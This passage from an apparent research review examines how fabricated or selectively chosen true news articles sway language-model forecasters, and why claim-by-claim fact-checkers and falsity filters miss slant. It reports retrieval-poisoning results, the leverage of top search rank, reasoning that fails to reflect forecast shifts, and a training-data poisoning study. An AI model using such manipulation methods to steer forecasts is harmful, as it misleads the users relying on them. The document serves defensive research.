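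Fabricated "yes" articles raised the standard Qwen forecast by 21.5 points, and "no" articles lowered it by 9.7. Part of this difference arose because extra articles tended to raise this model's forecasts whichever answer they supported. Correcting for the 3.6-point rise in the control gives effects of 17.9 points for "yes" articles and 13.3 for "no" articles.

Balanced articles can also change many individual forecasts. Without added articles, two runs of the standard Qwen forecaster differed by an average of 6 points, and 12% of forecasts crossed 50%. With balanced articles, between 17% and 32% crossed it, depending on the model and the direction. Researchers testing slanted articles without a balanced control would wrongly attribute these changes to slant.

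The balanced articles made all three forecasters less accurate on average. The cautious Qwen version's Brier score, for example, worsened from 0.184 to 0.227. Only 15% of the questions resolved yes and the forecasts were already too high, so raising them further usually made them less accurate.

A single fabricated "yes" article moved the standard Qwen forecaster by 13 points and ten moved it by 27, so the first article had by far the largest effect. The effect also depended on search rank. When the researchers added five articles, the average shift was 26 points if one of them ranked first in the search results, and 8 if the best ranked between seventh and twentieth. Relevance may explain part of this difference, because higher-ranked articles were also closer to the question. If true articles have similar effects, promoting one favorable report to the top of the results could shift a forecast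 much of the way that a long campaign would.

### The publisher's name

Lu and Zhang also put different publishers' names on the same fabricated articles. The average shift was 21.5 points with the names of major news agencies, 21.2 with obscure websites and 21.4 with the outlets most common in the collection. The publisher's name seems to have made no difference to the standard Qwen forecaster, so a contractor's bulletin might affect a forecast as much as a news agency's report of the same facts.

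This result differs from the tests in which an expert label changed models' answers. The forecasting system summarised each article before forecasting, so the publisher's name may have had little influence by that stage. The result also comes from one small model, and a larger one may make more use of the source.

The Ukraine study offers weak evidence that larger models treat sources differently. Predictions that cited the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, got the direction of the price right 51% of the time, compared with 62% for predictions that did not cite it. Predictions that cited Russian officials were right 62% of the time, compared with 52% for those that did not. Khandoga and colleagues suggest that the models discounted Russian claims but accepted the think tank's detailed accounts of attacks too readily. They acknowledge that the models may instead have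 cited the think tank more often on harder questions.

### Removing one real article at a time

The experiments above added material, whereas Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, removed real news articles one at a time. They used 354 questions and Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small model trained for forecasting. The questions were open-ended, so the model gave an answer and a probability that the answer was right.

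Removing one article moved the stated probability by more than 5 points in 460 of 1,303 cases (35%). This suggests that leaving out one true article often matters, but some of the movement was probably random. The researchers compared the average of three answers given with all the articles and the average of three given with one article removed. If answers to the same prompt had a standard deviation of 5 points, two such averages would differ by more than 5 points about 22% of the time even if nothing had been removed. The removals were not chosen to favor one side, so deliberate selection could have a larger effect.

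The model's written reasoning was a poor guide to these shifts. Sarfati and colleagues measured how much the reasoning changed beyond the normal variation between runs. The rank correlation between this change and the change in probability was only 0.215, where 1 is a perfect match. In 107 of the 460 cases with a large shift in probability, the reasoning changed no more than it would by chance. These measurements compare the words and characters of two texts, so they could miss a small change in wording that reverses an argument. Random variation in the probabilities would also have weakened the correlation.

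The model's reasoning more often revealed what had influenced its forecast when the researchers added a misleading fabricated article. On 81% of 489 questions, the model adopted the article's evidence and mentioned it in its reasoning. On only 2.5%, it adopted the evidence without mentioning it. A user who reads the reasoning can therefore often see which added article was influential. The influence of a missing article is much harder to see, since the reasoning is unlikely to mention something the model never read.

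On open-ended questions, accuracy seems to depend heavily on whether the retrieved articles contain the correct answer. Eternis-Forecaster 8B was right 86% to 94% of the time when they did, and 26% to 33% when they did not. The gap overstates the effect of selecting articles, because the press is more likely to name the eventual winner when a contest is easy to predict. Still, a set of true reports that never mentions the strongest candidate could make a forecast much less accurate.

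### When real news makes forecasts worse

Ordinary search results can produce larger errors than a single added article. On Lu and Zhang's 500 questions, the standard Qwen model's average forecast was 33% without any news and 49% with news it retrieved itself. Its Brier score worsened from 0.159 to 0.250. The news contained useful information, because it made the model slightly better at ranking the questions by likelihood. Still, always answering 15% would have scored 0.127, which is better than the model did with or without news.

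In *Hindcast*, Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026) found that retrieval usually improved forecasts but made them worse on some topics. They asked nine open models about 216 Polymarket questions and let them read only archived Reddit posts written before a cutoff date. Brier scores improved for eight of the nine models. Qwen3-32B had the largest proportional gain, from 0.234 to 0.179. These gains may be larger than usual because the researchers chose questions for which an automated check had found strong evidence in the archive.

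In a count covering eight of the models, the posts corrected 16 more decisions than they spoiled on sports questions, but spoiled 31 more than they corrected on entertainment questions. Nearly all the entertainment questions asked whether a song would reach number one on the Billboard chart, and nearly all resolved no. Without the posts, the models stayed close to the low base rate and were usually right, but when they saw the posts, they treated fans' excitement as evidence that a song would succeed.

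A fan's post can accurately express enthusiasm and still be weak evidence that a song will succeed. Suppose a song has a 5% chance of reaching number one, and such posts appear for 90% of the songs that get there and 60% of the contenders that don't. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, which raises the chance to only about 7%. A model that counts each excited post as separate evidence will forecast a much higher chance.

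Retrieval sometimes improved a model's probabilities while making its decisions worse. For Llama 3.1 8B, retrieval turned 91 correct decisions into wrong ones and corrected only 64, yet the Brier score improved from 0.250 to 0.230 because the model became less confident when it was wrong. If an event does not happen, forecasts of 55% and 95% both count as wrong decisions, but the first has a Brier score of 0.30 and the second 0.90.

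In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, larger models answered 150 questions both without news and with up to ten news snippets. The table shows the share of correct answers before and after adding the news for three of the six categories, along with the average for all six.

| Model | Entertainment | Technology | Finance | All categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68% → 56% | 68% → 52% | 44% → 56% | 63% → 61% |
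| DeepSeek-R1 | 68% → 40% | 64% → 48% | 48% → 52% | 63% → 59% |
| GPT-4.1 | 64% → 44% | 72% → 64% | 40% → 68% | 66% → 63% |
| GPT-5 | 52% → 56% | 68% → 68% | 56% → 60% | 63% → 66% |

Each category had only 25 questions, so one answer changes a figure by 4 percentage points. Even so, the news lowered accuracy for three of the four models on both entertainment and technology, and raised it for all four on finance. GPT-5 was the only model that improved overall, which may mean that stronger models make better use of the same news.

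The paper describes a model that gave too much weight to a rumour. The question was whether US tariffs on China would be above 150% by the end of June. Without news, the model answered no with 85% confidence, citing precedent and the difficulty of changing policy. After reading headlines from April and May suggesting that tariffs were likely to rise to 150%, it answered yes with 65% confidence. If these figures are its confidence in each answer, its probability of yes rose 50 percentage points, from 15% to 65%. The headlines described only a possible rise, which did not meet the question's requirement that tariffs above 150% be in force by the deadline.

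Another example shows a bias towards recent news. A model was asked whether the S&P 500 would be above 6,050 on 13 June. It first answered no, because the index was struggling to pass 6,000 and few trading days remained. After reading recent stories about record highs and analysts raising their targets to 6,100, it answered yes and was wrong. Recent reports are often the most useful, but these mostly described optimism about a rise that had not yet happened.

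These two cases show that a model can make a serious mistake after reading real news that nobody arranged to mislead it. The researchers picked them as examples, so they don't show how often such large changes occur.

### Which results can be compared

The table brings together the main measurements. "Points" are percentage points.

| Study | Material | Models | Measure | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
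| Khandoga and colleagues | English-language news, chart, map and comments | Three commercial models | Average bias against the market price after seven days | +2.0 → +3.4 points |
| Khandoga and colleagues | The same, plus Ukrainian sources | Same three | Same | +3.4 → +3.2 points |
| Zhang and Stadie | One genuine article | Up to four recent models | Decision flips on market questions | 17.4%, with a floor of 6.9% |
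| Zhang and Stadie | One fabricated article | Four recent models | Same | 51.6%, with the same floor |
| Lu and Zhang | Five balanced articles | Three forecasters built on small models | Average shift in the probability of "yes" | +3 to +7 points |
| Lu and Zhang | Five fabricated "yes" articles | Same three | Same, beyond the effect of balanced articles | +13 to +22 points |
| Sarfati and colleagues | One real article removed | One small model | Share of removals that moved the stated probability by over 5 points | 35% |
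| Ye and colleagues | Reddit posts | Nine open models | Brier score | Better for eight, worse for one |
| *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* | Up to ten news snippets | Four commercial and open models | Share of correct answers | From −4 to +3 points |

The two Zhang and Stadie rows can be compared with each other, as can the two Lu and Zhang rows and the two Khandoga rows. Comparisons between studies are much less reliable because they measure movement differently. A decision flips only when the forecast crosses 50%, so a 2-point shift from 49% to 51% counts as a flip but a 20-point shift from 60% to 80% does not. Upward and downward movements can cancel out in the Ukraine study's average bias, whereas the removal study counts large movements in either direction. The scores in the last two rows could stay the same even if the news moved every forecast a long way, as long as it helped as often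 as it hurt.

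## Why fact-checking and falsity detectors do not catch it

One defence is to check each article before the forecasting model reads it. Most automatic checks are falsity detectors, which accept or reject text based on whether its statements are true or invented. They can remove a lot of fabricated evidence, but they have no basis for rejecting an article in which every statement is true.

### Checking an article claim by claim

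Fact-checking software usually splits a text into short claims, retrieves evidence on each one, labels each claim and combines the labels into a score. *VERIFACT* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds on this design. A language model extracts the claims and rewrites them so that each makes sense by itself, for instance by replacing "it" with a name. The software then runs several Google searches for each claim, and a model uses the results to label the claim "supported", "contradicted" or "undecided".

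Suppose a local website publishes this on 1 May: "Crews finished the Eastmere bridge deck two weeks early. The council has approved the remaining money, and the mayor says that crews are working weekends." The software might process it as follows.

| Claim | Evidence found | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The contractor finished the deck of the Eastmere bridge two weeks early | Contractor's schedule and site log | Supported |
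| Eastmere council approved the remaining money for the bridge | Council minutes | Supported |
| The mayor of Eastmere said that crews were working weekends | Recording of a press conference | Supported |

The article scores three out of three. It leaves out the welds, the expansion joints and the contractor's record, and none of the searches covers them. Even if a search for the deck returned the report on the welds, the label should stay the same, because a deck can be ahead of schedule even if welds need redoing. If the article had instead invented an inspector's approval of the welds, the software would have had a false claim to find.

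This score measures precision, the share of a text's claims that the evidence supports. Recall is the share of the relevant facts that the text includes, and Liu and colleagues note that few earlier methods measure it. They compiled lists of reference facts to measure recall, and found that the language models with the highest precision did not always have the highest recall. The Eastmere article has 100% precision and 50% recall, since it reports three of the six known facts. An article containing only the three discouraging facts would get the same scores, because recall measures how much is missing but not whether the omissions favor one outcome. A forecasting system also usually has no reference list from which to calculate recall.

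Splitting a text into claims can also remove context that the writer included. Liu and colleagues had four annotators examine 451 claims that an earlier checker had extracted from language models' answers. About 13% of the claims were incomplete, and half of those had lost a condition. One answer said the price of gold could fall by 20 to 50% or more if demand for gold jewellery disappeared, but the checker extracted only the fall in price. The earlier checker also missed an average of 1.2 causal or time relations per answer, and suggestive arrangements depend on such links. The researchers' own checker made fewer of these mistakes, but reading a text more carefully cannot restore a condition that the writer left out.

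### Every selection gets the same score

The Eastmere result does not depend on the details of the article. Let *t*(*s*) be 1 if a statement *s* is true and 0 if it is false. A typical checker gives a displayed set *S* the score

score(*S*) = sum of *t*(*s*) over *S* ÷ number of statements in *S*.

If every statement in *S* is true, the score is 1 no matter which statements were selected. *S* also passes a stricter test that rejects any text containing a false statement. But P(event | *S*) can change a lot with the selection, so a test that depends only on whether each statement is true cannot distinguish a balanced selection from a slanted one.

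There are 63 ways to select one or more of the six Eastmere reports. All 63 selections score 100%, although they can lead to forecasts as far apart as 15% and 80%. In the ten-report example, the selections also have identical scores, but they lead to forecasts from 2% to 56%.

A more accurate falsity detector would not help, because even a perfect one would pass every selection of true statements. An inaccurate detector might reject some true reports by mistake, but this would improve the forecast only if it happened to reject the ones skewing it. This argument does not cover tests that also use other information, such as the order of the statements or a comparison with the omitted reports.

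Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, tested claim-by-claim checkers on stories that mislead through the order of events. They used a language model to split each of 1,303 summaries of literary texts and television episodes into events, shuffled the events, and had the model retell them as a continuous story. In one example, a man is violent, the couple break up, and the woman later goes out with someone else. The reordered version puts the outing first, so it seems to have provoked the violence.

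Each checker compared the stories with the original source. Zheng and colleagues measured how often a checker scored an accurate summary above a reordered one. Guessing would give 50%. FactScore, which splits a text into small facts and checks each one separately, reached 50.5%. The language model behind it, GPT-4o mini, reached 64.2% when it judged the whole text at once, the best result of any existing checker they tested. Checking the facts separately therefore removed nearly all of the model's limited ability to detect the reordering.

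These stories contain the same events as the accurate summary, so they test reordering rather than selection. They are also partly false, because the researchers told the model to write each event as if it happened after the one before. A selection of reports can be slanted without containing even that kind of error.

### Rating what a text implies

Fact-checkers judge more than literal truth. RMIT ABC Fact Check, an Australian service, has used verdicts such as "Misleading" and "Not The Full Story", which *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) places in a category between true and false. *AVeriTeC* (2023), a dataset of 4,568 real claims for testing fact-checking software, added "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking" to the usual labels of "supported", "refuted" and "not enough evidence".

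Such labels can work when a checker can state the implied claim and look it up. A reader of the Eastmere article may infer that the repair has had no setbacks. The inspector's order shows otherwise, so a fact-checker could fairly rate the article "Not The Full Story". To do this, the checker has to work out what readers will infer and then search for evidence against it.

Checking whether each conclusion follows logically from the facts is not enough either. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (2026) argues that a valid conclusion can still mislead, because people infer more from a sentence than it logically implies. For example, "the deck is finished" logically implies "the deck or the joints are finished", but a reader of the second sentence would probably think the writer did not know which. In *SoK*, a survey of logic-based and other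 formal methods for fact-checking, Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) accept this as a limit of those methods.

### A future event has no verdict yet

For a forecaster, the most important claim an article implies is often that the event will happen. On 1 May nobody can look up whether the Eastmere bridge will reopen by 30 June, so a checker should label this claim "not enough evidence". It should give the same label whether its evidence is the encouraging article, a discouraging one or all six reports together, so the label again fails to separate a slanted set from a balanced one.

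Waiting for the outcome does not help, because by then the forecast is no longer useful, and a slanted article may have pointed to the right outcome by luck.

A checker could instead assess the claim that the available evidence favors reopening on time. It could do this on 1 May, but it would have to collect the relevant reports and estimate the probability they support. That is the forecaster's job, and a checker that used the same search results could make the same mistake.

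Models also sometimes give a verdict when they have no relevant evidence. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, gave models 300 AVeriTeC claims with passages that were only about other claims. Single models, and a procedure in which several models proposed and audited evidence, still gave verdicts on 7% to 14% of the claims. Some of these verdicts may have been right because the models could have learned the answers in training, but a model cannot have learned the outcome of a future event that way.

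### How consistently people and models apply the labels

People do not always agree on a verdict, even for past events. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) cites an agreement score of 0.62 for the people who labelled the AVeriTeC dataset, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. The dataset's creators did not report a separate score for the "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking" label. Most claims have other labels, so agreement on this one could be much lower.

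*NewsBench* (2026), which evaluates AI news reporting, reports an agreement score of only 0.39 among experts judging whether claims were accurate. Fact-checkers later reviewed over 200 claims that the experts had marked true and an AI judge had marked false. In 60% of cases, the AI judge was right or the claim was ambiguous. One such claim was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile program had expired, when some remained. Given this much disagreement about accuracy, experts may well disagree even more about what a text implies.

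Annotators can agree closely when they have the missing context. In Li and colleagues' study of misleading news previews, the annotators' agreement score was at least 0.81. They could read the full article behind each preview, and the researchers had already removed disputed cases. A forecaster has no single full article to compare with its search results.

Verdicts from different organisations are also hard to combine. Kekatos and colleagues note that one organisation uses a six-point scale and another a five-point scale ending in "uncheckable", with no agreed way to convert between them.

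Language models often label a claim as supported or refuted when the evidence is mixed. Xu gave four models 150 claims that AVeriTeC labels as conflicting, together with the evidence for each. The instructions explained the "conflicting" label, told the models not to choose a side in such cases and included three examples. The models still answered "supported" or "refuted" on 21% to 48% of the claims. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N95 masks for long periods. A panel of three models answered "refuted" with an average confidence of 0.96.

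The models had often detected the conflict. When Xu asked two of them separately whether the evidence pointed both ways, they answered yes for about two-thirds of the claims on which they had wrongly chosen a side. Complete fact-checking systems, which must find their own evidence, do no better. According to Pavlíček and colleagues, no system in the second AVeriTeC competition scored above 0.1 on either the conflicting claims or those without enough evidence. One difficulty is a shortage of examples. *AIC CTU system at AVeriTeC* (2024) reports that fewer than 7% of the training claims carry the conflicting label.

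The models in Xu's test at least had evidence from both sides. If a forecasting system retrieves only encouraging reports, its model has no conflict to detect.

There is also a drawback to asking a model directly how misleading a claim is. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) compared GPT-5.4 mini's misleadingness scores with verdicts from PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site.

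| PolitiFact verdict | Claims | Average misleadingness score |
|---|---|---|
| True | 67 | 0.37 |
| Mostly true | 134 | 0.55 |
| Mostly false | 200 | 0.77 |
| False | 1,758 | 0.90 |

The scores rank the verdict categories in the right order, but the study's cutoff flags 92% of the false or mostly false claims and also 48% of the true or mostly true ones. Some of the accurate claims may have been misleading, so flagging them was not necessarily a mistake. Still, a forecasting system that used this cutoff could lose a lot of accurate information.

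### The case for fact-checking

In *Attacks by Content*, Schlichtkrull (2025) argues that AI agents should use automated fact-checking to defend themselves against false, biased and misleading documents. The paper tested models on 60 fictional scenarios about subjects such as finance, healthcare and charity. In each one, a model had to decide whether to include a retrieved document in a summary for its user. Without help, 19 models included 89% of the documents on average.

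Schlichtkrull then added a sentence refuting the document, a critical note about its source, or both. The table shows the share of documents that three of the models passed on.

| Model | No help | Refutation | Source note | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 45% | 25% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 43% | 12% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62% | 15% | 2% | 0% |

Models can evidently make good use of a refutation, but here the test supplied it. An accurate article has no false statement to refute, so a checker would have to find the missing context. A source note might help with a bulletin from Eastmere's contractor by pointing out that the contractor has an interest in good news. It would help less with a fair reporter's story that an investor had promoted. Schlichtkrull does not present fact-checking as a guarantee and puts the best systems' accuracy on real-world claims at 60 to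 65%, but the subset argument would apply even if they were 100% accurate.

Schlichtkrull also recommends searching databases of published fact-checks, since misleading claims often recur. These databases contain few accurate claims. According to *Fact-check?* (2026), 39 fact-checking organisations rated only 8% of about 116,000 claims true, or 11% including "mostly true" verdicts. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) explains that fact-checkers favor claims that have spread widely or could do so, and that they do not publish every investigation. A slanted but true report about a local bridge will therefore probably have no published fact-check, and the lack of one is little evidence that the report is balanced.

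### Filters for fabricated, irrelevant and machine-written text

Some filters judge a passage without looking up its claims. Zhang and Stadie showed four models 975 passages one at a time and asked them whether each passage was fabricated.

| Model | Fabricated passages flagged | Genuine passages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100% | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 | 100% | 42% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 92% | 20% |
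| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 68% |
| All four | 98% | 46% |

Overall, fabricated passages were about 2.1 times as likely to be flagged as real ones (98% versus 46%). Only one in five passages in the test was fabricated, so a flagged passage had just a 35% chance of being fake. Zhang and Stadie attribute the false alarms to the models' inability to confirm events after their training ended, which makes real news look much like invented news. The models did better when they could compare passages. When told that exactly one of five was fabricated, they picked the right one 94% of the time.

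Zhang and Stadie also used this test to filter text before it reached a forecaster. The filter removed 99.7% of fabricated articles, 34% of ordinary genuine passages and 47% of the genuine new articles they added as a control. When they changed one fact in genuine articles to support a chosen answer, it removed 35% of them, about the same share as for ordinary genuine passages.

Nobody appears to have tested this filter on genuine reports chosen for their direction, so its effect on them can only be inferred. If it treats them like other genuine passages, it will remove a third to a half of them whichever side they support, and the rest will be just as one-sided. In the ten-report example, suppose each of the four favorable reports has a 34% chance of being removed. The average forecast then falls from 56% to 42%, which is still far above the 10% that the full pool supports. The filter could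 even add slant if it flags surprising reports more often than routine ones. For example, an order to redo eleven welds may look more like an invention than a council vote does.

Relevance filters tend to keep articles written for the question, so in Lu and Zhang's tests a stricter filter increased the share of fabricated articles. The standard filter kept up to ten articles, about four of them fabricated, while the stricter one kept up to five, nearly four of them fabricated. This suggests that a strict filter could also make a selection of genuine reports more slanted, by keeping those that directly address the question and discarding less direct evidence, such as the contractor's record on other bridges.

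A perplexity filter looks for machine-written style. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model:

perplexity = exp(−average log probability of each token, given the tokens before it).

A perplexity of 9 means that the model's average uncertainty equals that of a choice among nine equally likely tokens. In Lu and Zhang's test, the median perplexity was 2.9 for fabricated articles and 8.9 for genuine news. A cutoff that rejected 5% of genuine news removed every fabricated article, but only 31% of them when the researchers generated more varied text.

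Genuine news reports chosen to push a forecast in one direction should pass this filter about 95% of the time, like other news, though this is also an inference. An accurate bulletin from Eastmere's contractor might fail if it was written with a language model and would probably pass if a press officer put the same facts in their own words, regardless of what it left out.

Lu and Zhang also tried accepting articles only from the 2,000 most common publishers in their collection. This stopped fabricated articles from obscure websites as long as the publisher labels were genuine. The filter would not stop a one-sided selection of stories from major newspapers.

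### Vaccine stories on Facebook

*Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook* (Allen, Watts and Rand, *Science*, 2024) estimated how 13,206 Facebook links affected people's intention to get a COVID-19 vaccine, using experiments on 18,725 people, crowdsourced ratings and machine learning. According to Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation*, unflagged content that encouraged doubts about vaccines had 46 times the impact of misinformation that fact-checkers had flagged.

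MIT Sloan (2024) reports that the unflagged content was less persuasive but far more widely seen, which explains its greater total impact. For that impact to be 46 times greater, it must have had more than 46 times as many views. The *Chicago Tribune* reported in one headline that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after getting a vaccine and that health officials were investigating why. CIDRAP's *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance* reports that more than 50 million Facebook users saw the headline, and that it had over six times as many views as all the flagged content combined. The headline was accurate but omitted how many people would have died within two weeks without a vaccine.

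The study does not measure the effect of true statements alone, because fact-checkers cannot examine every post and some of the unflagged content may have been false. The total impact is also an estimate based on people's stated intentions, not a count of missed vaccinations. The main lesson for a forecasting system is that exposure matters. Search results also favor prominent and widely copied stories, so removing only the articles that fact-checkers have flagged could leave the most influential ones in place.

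### A misleading account with the right number

Checking a figure can miss a misleading account built around it. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) studied this in a model's training data, not in retrieved articles. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts said that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had taken legal action against 183 people, but had charged only 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires.

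Tian and Rizoiu trained a Qwen3.5 model on passages that paired one of the two numbers with either the phrase "arrests for arson" or an accurate description of the charges. They asked the model for accounts of the fires and counted how many included the claim that police had arrested people for arson.

| Number in the training passages | "Arrests for arson" | Accurate description of charges |
|---|---|---|
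| 24 (correct) | 7 of 12 answers | 0 of 12 |
| 183 (inflated) | 8 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

The correct number did little to prevent the arson story. In a related experiment, 15 of 36 answers mentioned arson arrests after training on the misleading posts themselves, compared with one of 36 after training on neutral text. Only seven of those 15 gave the false figure of 183, so an audit that searched for that number would have missed the other eight.

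The phrase "arrests for arson" was wrong, so these passages are not examples of slanted but true evidence. A checker that examined the phrase as well as the number could have caught the error. If the passages had suggested the same story using only accurate statements, a checker would have found nothing false to reject.

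## Looking for slant instead of falsehood

Checking only whether statements are true gives every selection of true reports the same score, so a test for slant has to compare the selection with something else. Researchers have compared selections with other coverage of the same event, the conclusion a reader draws, the author's apparent purpose, or the pool of documents a search could have reached. They designed most of these methods to detect misinformation or audit AI research tools. None of the tests described here measured a forecast, so their value to a forecaster is partly inferred.

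### Comparing an article with other coverage

*On Context-aware Detection of Cherry-picking in News Reporting* (Jaradat, Zhang and Li, 2024) presents an early detector of important facts that an article leaves out. Given an Eastmere article that mentions only the early deck, the council's money and the weekend crews, the detector collects other outlets' articles about the repair and splits them into sentences. A language model, with another outlet's article as context, then labels each sentence as important to the event or not. For each important sentence, the detector searches the original article for one with a similar meaning. If the order to redo the welds is labeled important and nothing similar appears, the detector counts it as a missing fact.

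To train and test the model, ten members of a university lab rated the importance of statements about 82 controversial events. A small model given only the statement was right 62% of the time, about the same as labeling every statement important. Adding 100 words of a Reuters article raised this to 85%, and the best model, given 500 words, reached 90%. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its positive labels that were right with the share of positive cases it found, was 89%. Results were comparable when a summary of one left-leaning and one right-leaning article replaced the neutral article, so a system may not need to find an unbiased source.

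The 89% covers only the judgment of importance. To test the whole detector, Jaradat and colleagues ran it on 2,453 other events and compared each outlet's average number of missing facts with two published ratings of political bias. The correlations were 0.28 and 0.32, where 1 is a perfect match, and neither was statistically significant. These weak correlations don't prove that the detector fails, because the ratings also cover other kinds of bias, such as loaded wording, but they leave little evidence that it works from start to finish.

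A fact can also matter to a forecast without being important to the event. If no article about the Eastmere repair mentions the contractor's four late bridges, comparing those articles would not reveal them.

Later detectors use language models to describe what is missing. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces OmiGraph, which takes a news item and finds the most similar articles from the preceding few days. It splits the item and these articles into segments, then pairs each of the item's segments with segments from the articles. For each pair, a language model classifies whether the item omits something and generates a possible reason, such as "to downplay the political motivations behind actions". OmiGraph turns the segments and possible reasons into a network, and a trained classifier uses this network and the item's text to label the item real or misinformation.

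*Latent Causal Void* (Li, Jian and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that records the fact missing from a news item instead of a reason for omitting it. The detector retrieves three articles from the preceding seven days. A language model compares each sentence of the news item with each article and writes a short phrase giving a fact that the article contains and the sentence lacks, or reports that nothing is missing. A classifier then uses these phrases to help judge whether the item is real or fake. In one example, a news item blamed street protests on a mayor's speech, while the retrieved articles described a budget crisis and stalled talks with a union. Including these facts changed the detector's verdict from a weak "real" to a confident "fake".

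Both papers used the same collections of English and Chinese posts and claims. The table gives F1 scores averaged over the real and misinformation classes.

| Detector | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Standard text classifier | 71.1% | 78.5% |
| The same classifier with OmiGraph | 75.3% | 84.1% |
| OmiGraph with its best partner classifier | 76.1% | 85.9% |
| Latent Causal Void | 78.6% | 88.7% |
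| Latent Causal Void without other coverage | 74.2% | 84.4% |

The English figure of 76.1% can't be exactly right, because it is higher than both of the class scores it is supposed to average, which Wang and colleagues give as 75.9% and 75.3%. The error is small and does not change the ranking. Other coverage helps, since removing it lowers Latent Causal Void's score by more than four points in each language.

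These scores don't show how well either detector finds slanted but true evidence. The labels are "real" and "misinformation", and many of the misinformation items probably contain false statements. One item that OmiGraph caught said that Chicago officials had adopted an official policy of protecting criminals who prey on residents. The omitted context was the city's dispute with the federal government over immigration enforcement, but a fact-checker could have rejected the claim without that context. The English items are also short, averaging about one and a half sentences.

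Another result suggests that OmiGraph does not depend entirely on finding the missing facts. Wang and colleagues replaced the retrieved news with context made up by a language model. The English F1 score was 73.4% with a simple prompt and 74.2% with one guided by a list of common omissions, so more than half of the improvement over the standard classifier remained without any real news. The classifier may have learned what kinds of claims tend to lack context. That could help it spot misinformation, but it would not give a forecaster the missing facts themselves, such as the eleven faulty welds.

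Honest articles leave things out too, and almost any sentence lacks most of the facts in a full article on the same subject. A language model sorted the omissions in 500 articles from each language into eight types. Misinformation more often lacked comparisons and other people's viewpoints, while real news more often simplified complex issues. An omission matters to a forecaster if the missing fact would change the probability, and omissions matter especially if they all favor one outcome.

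A forecasting system might therefore benefit more from the missing facts than from the verdict. If a tool like Latent Causal Void generated "inspector ordered eleven welds redone", the system could look up that report and add it to the displayed evidence. The tool would need adjusting, because Li and colleagues limited each phrase to 16 tokens, which leaves little room for a date or a condition.

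### Checking whether posts support a conclusion

The Grounded Monitor, which Hu and colleagues built after their rumour experiments, compares the posts with the claim they seem to support. A language model gives each post one of four labels:

- direct support, if the post would establish the claim if accurate
- suggestive, if it makes the claim plausible without establishing it
- opposing, if it is evidence against the claim
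- irrelevant.

The monitor then calculates how strongly the series promotes the claim:

promotion = (direct + suggestive − opposing) ÷ (half the number of posts, rounded up).

The monitor limits the score to between 0 and 1, and raises an alarm if the score is at least 0.5 and no post gives direct support. Suppose the claim is that Eastmere's site manager resigned over a serious fault. Three posts say that an inspector visited, that crews stopped work that afternoon and that the manager resigned the next day. A fourth is about a bakery near the bridge. Three posts are suggestive and one is irrelevant, so the score is 3/2. The monitor cuts this to 1 and raises an alarm. A post quoting a resignation letter that blamed the fault would count as direct support and prevent the alarm.

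Hu and colleagues compared misleading series about 158 rumours with ordinary posts about the same events, arranged in chronological order. They also used the system that built the misleading series to write posts promoting 80 true claims.

| Measure | Misleading series | Chronological posts | Series promoting true claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average promotion score | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.89 |
| Series with direct support | 6.3% | not reported | 38.8% |
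| Series that raised an alarm | 91.1% | 4.4% | about 60% (estimate) |

The difference between 91.1% and 4.4% is less impressive than it looks because the chronological posts were an easy comparison. They were a random sample of coverage of the event, so most had little to do with the rumour. A forecasting system searches for articles about its question, and those articles will usually bear on the outcome whether or not anyone has slanted them.

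The series promoting true claims are a harder test. Their promotion scores were almost the same as those of the misleading series, so only direct support could separate the two groups. The monitor found no direct support in 61% of the series promoting true claims. It flagged 97% of the misleading series that lacked direct support. If it flagged the same share of the true-claim series that lacked direct support, it would have flagged about 60% of all the true-claim series.

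In a further test, four small models judged the rumours and the true claims with and without the monitor. A decision counted as correct if the model accepted a true claim or did not accept a rumour. The monitor improved accuracy by 11.2 to 29.0 percentage points with the original posts. With new posts written around invented names, the gain was 5.6 to 13.7 points, and accuracy reached 68.3% to 76.8%.

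These gains came partly from a new way to answer. With the monitor, models could choose "uncertain" as well as "true" or "false", and the alarm included an instruction to prefer "uncertain" to "true" if the posts only suggested the claim. "Uncertain" counted as correct for every rumour, so a model that gave that answer to all 238 claims would have scored 158/238, or 66.4%, without reading the posts. The actual results ranged from about 2 to about 10 points above that. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment measures the combined effect of the alarm and the extra answer.

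### Why the support test does not suit forecasts

Evidence available today rarely establishes that something will happen next month. A bridge deck finished early, an approved budget and a clean inspection would all make the Eastmere bridge more likely to open on time, but none of them guarantees it. Almost every forecast would therefore fail the test for direct support, and the alarm would depend only on the promotion score, which measures how far the reports lean one way.

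With ten reports, each either favorable or unfavorable, the alarm sounds if at least seven are favorable. With the probabilities from the ten-report example, the complete, honest pool would raise an alarm 38% of the time when the event will happen and 5% of the time when it will not. An alarm from the full pool therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 7 in favor of the event, and a model that responded by answering "uncertain" would ignore strong evidence. The four favorable reports shown alone would also raise an alarm, so an alarm would not show whether the model had seen the full pool or only the favorable reports.

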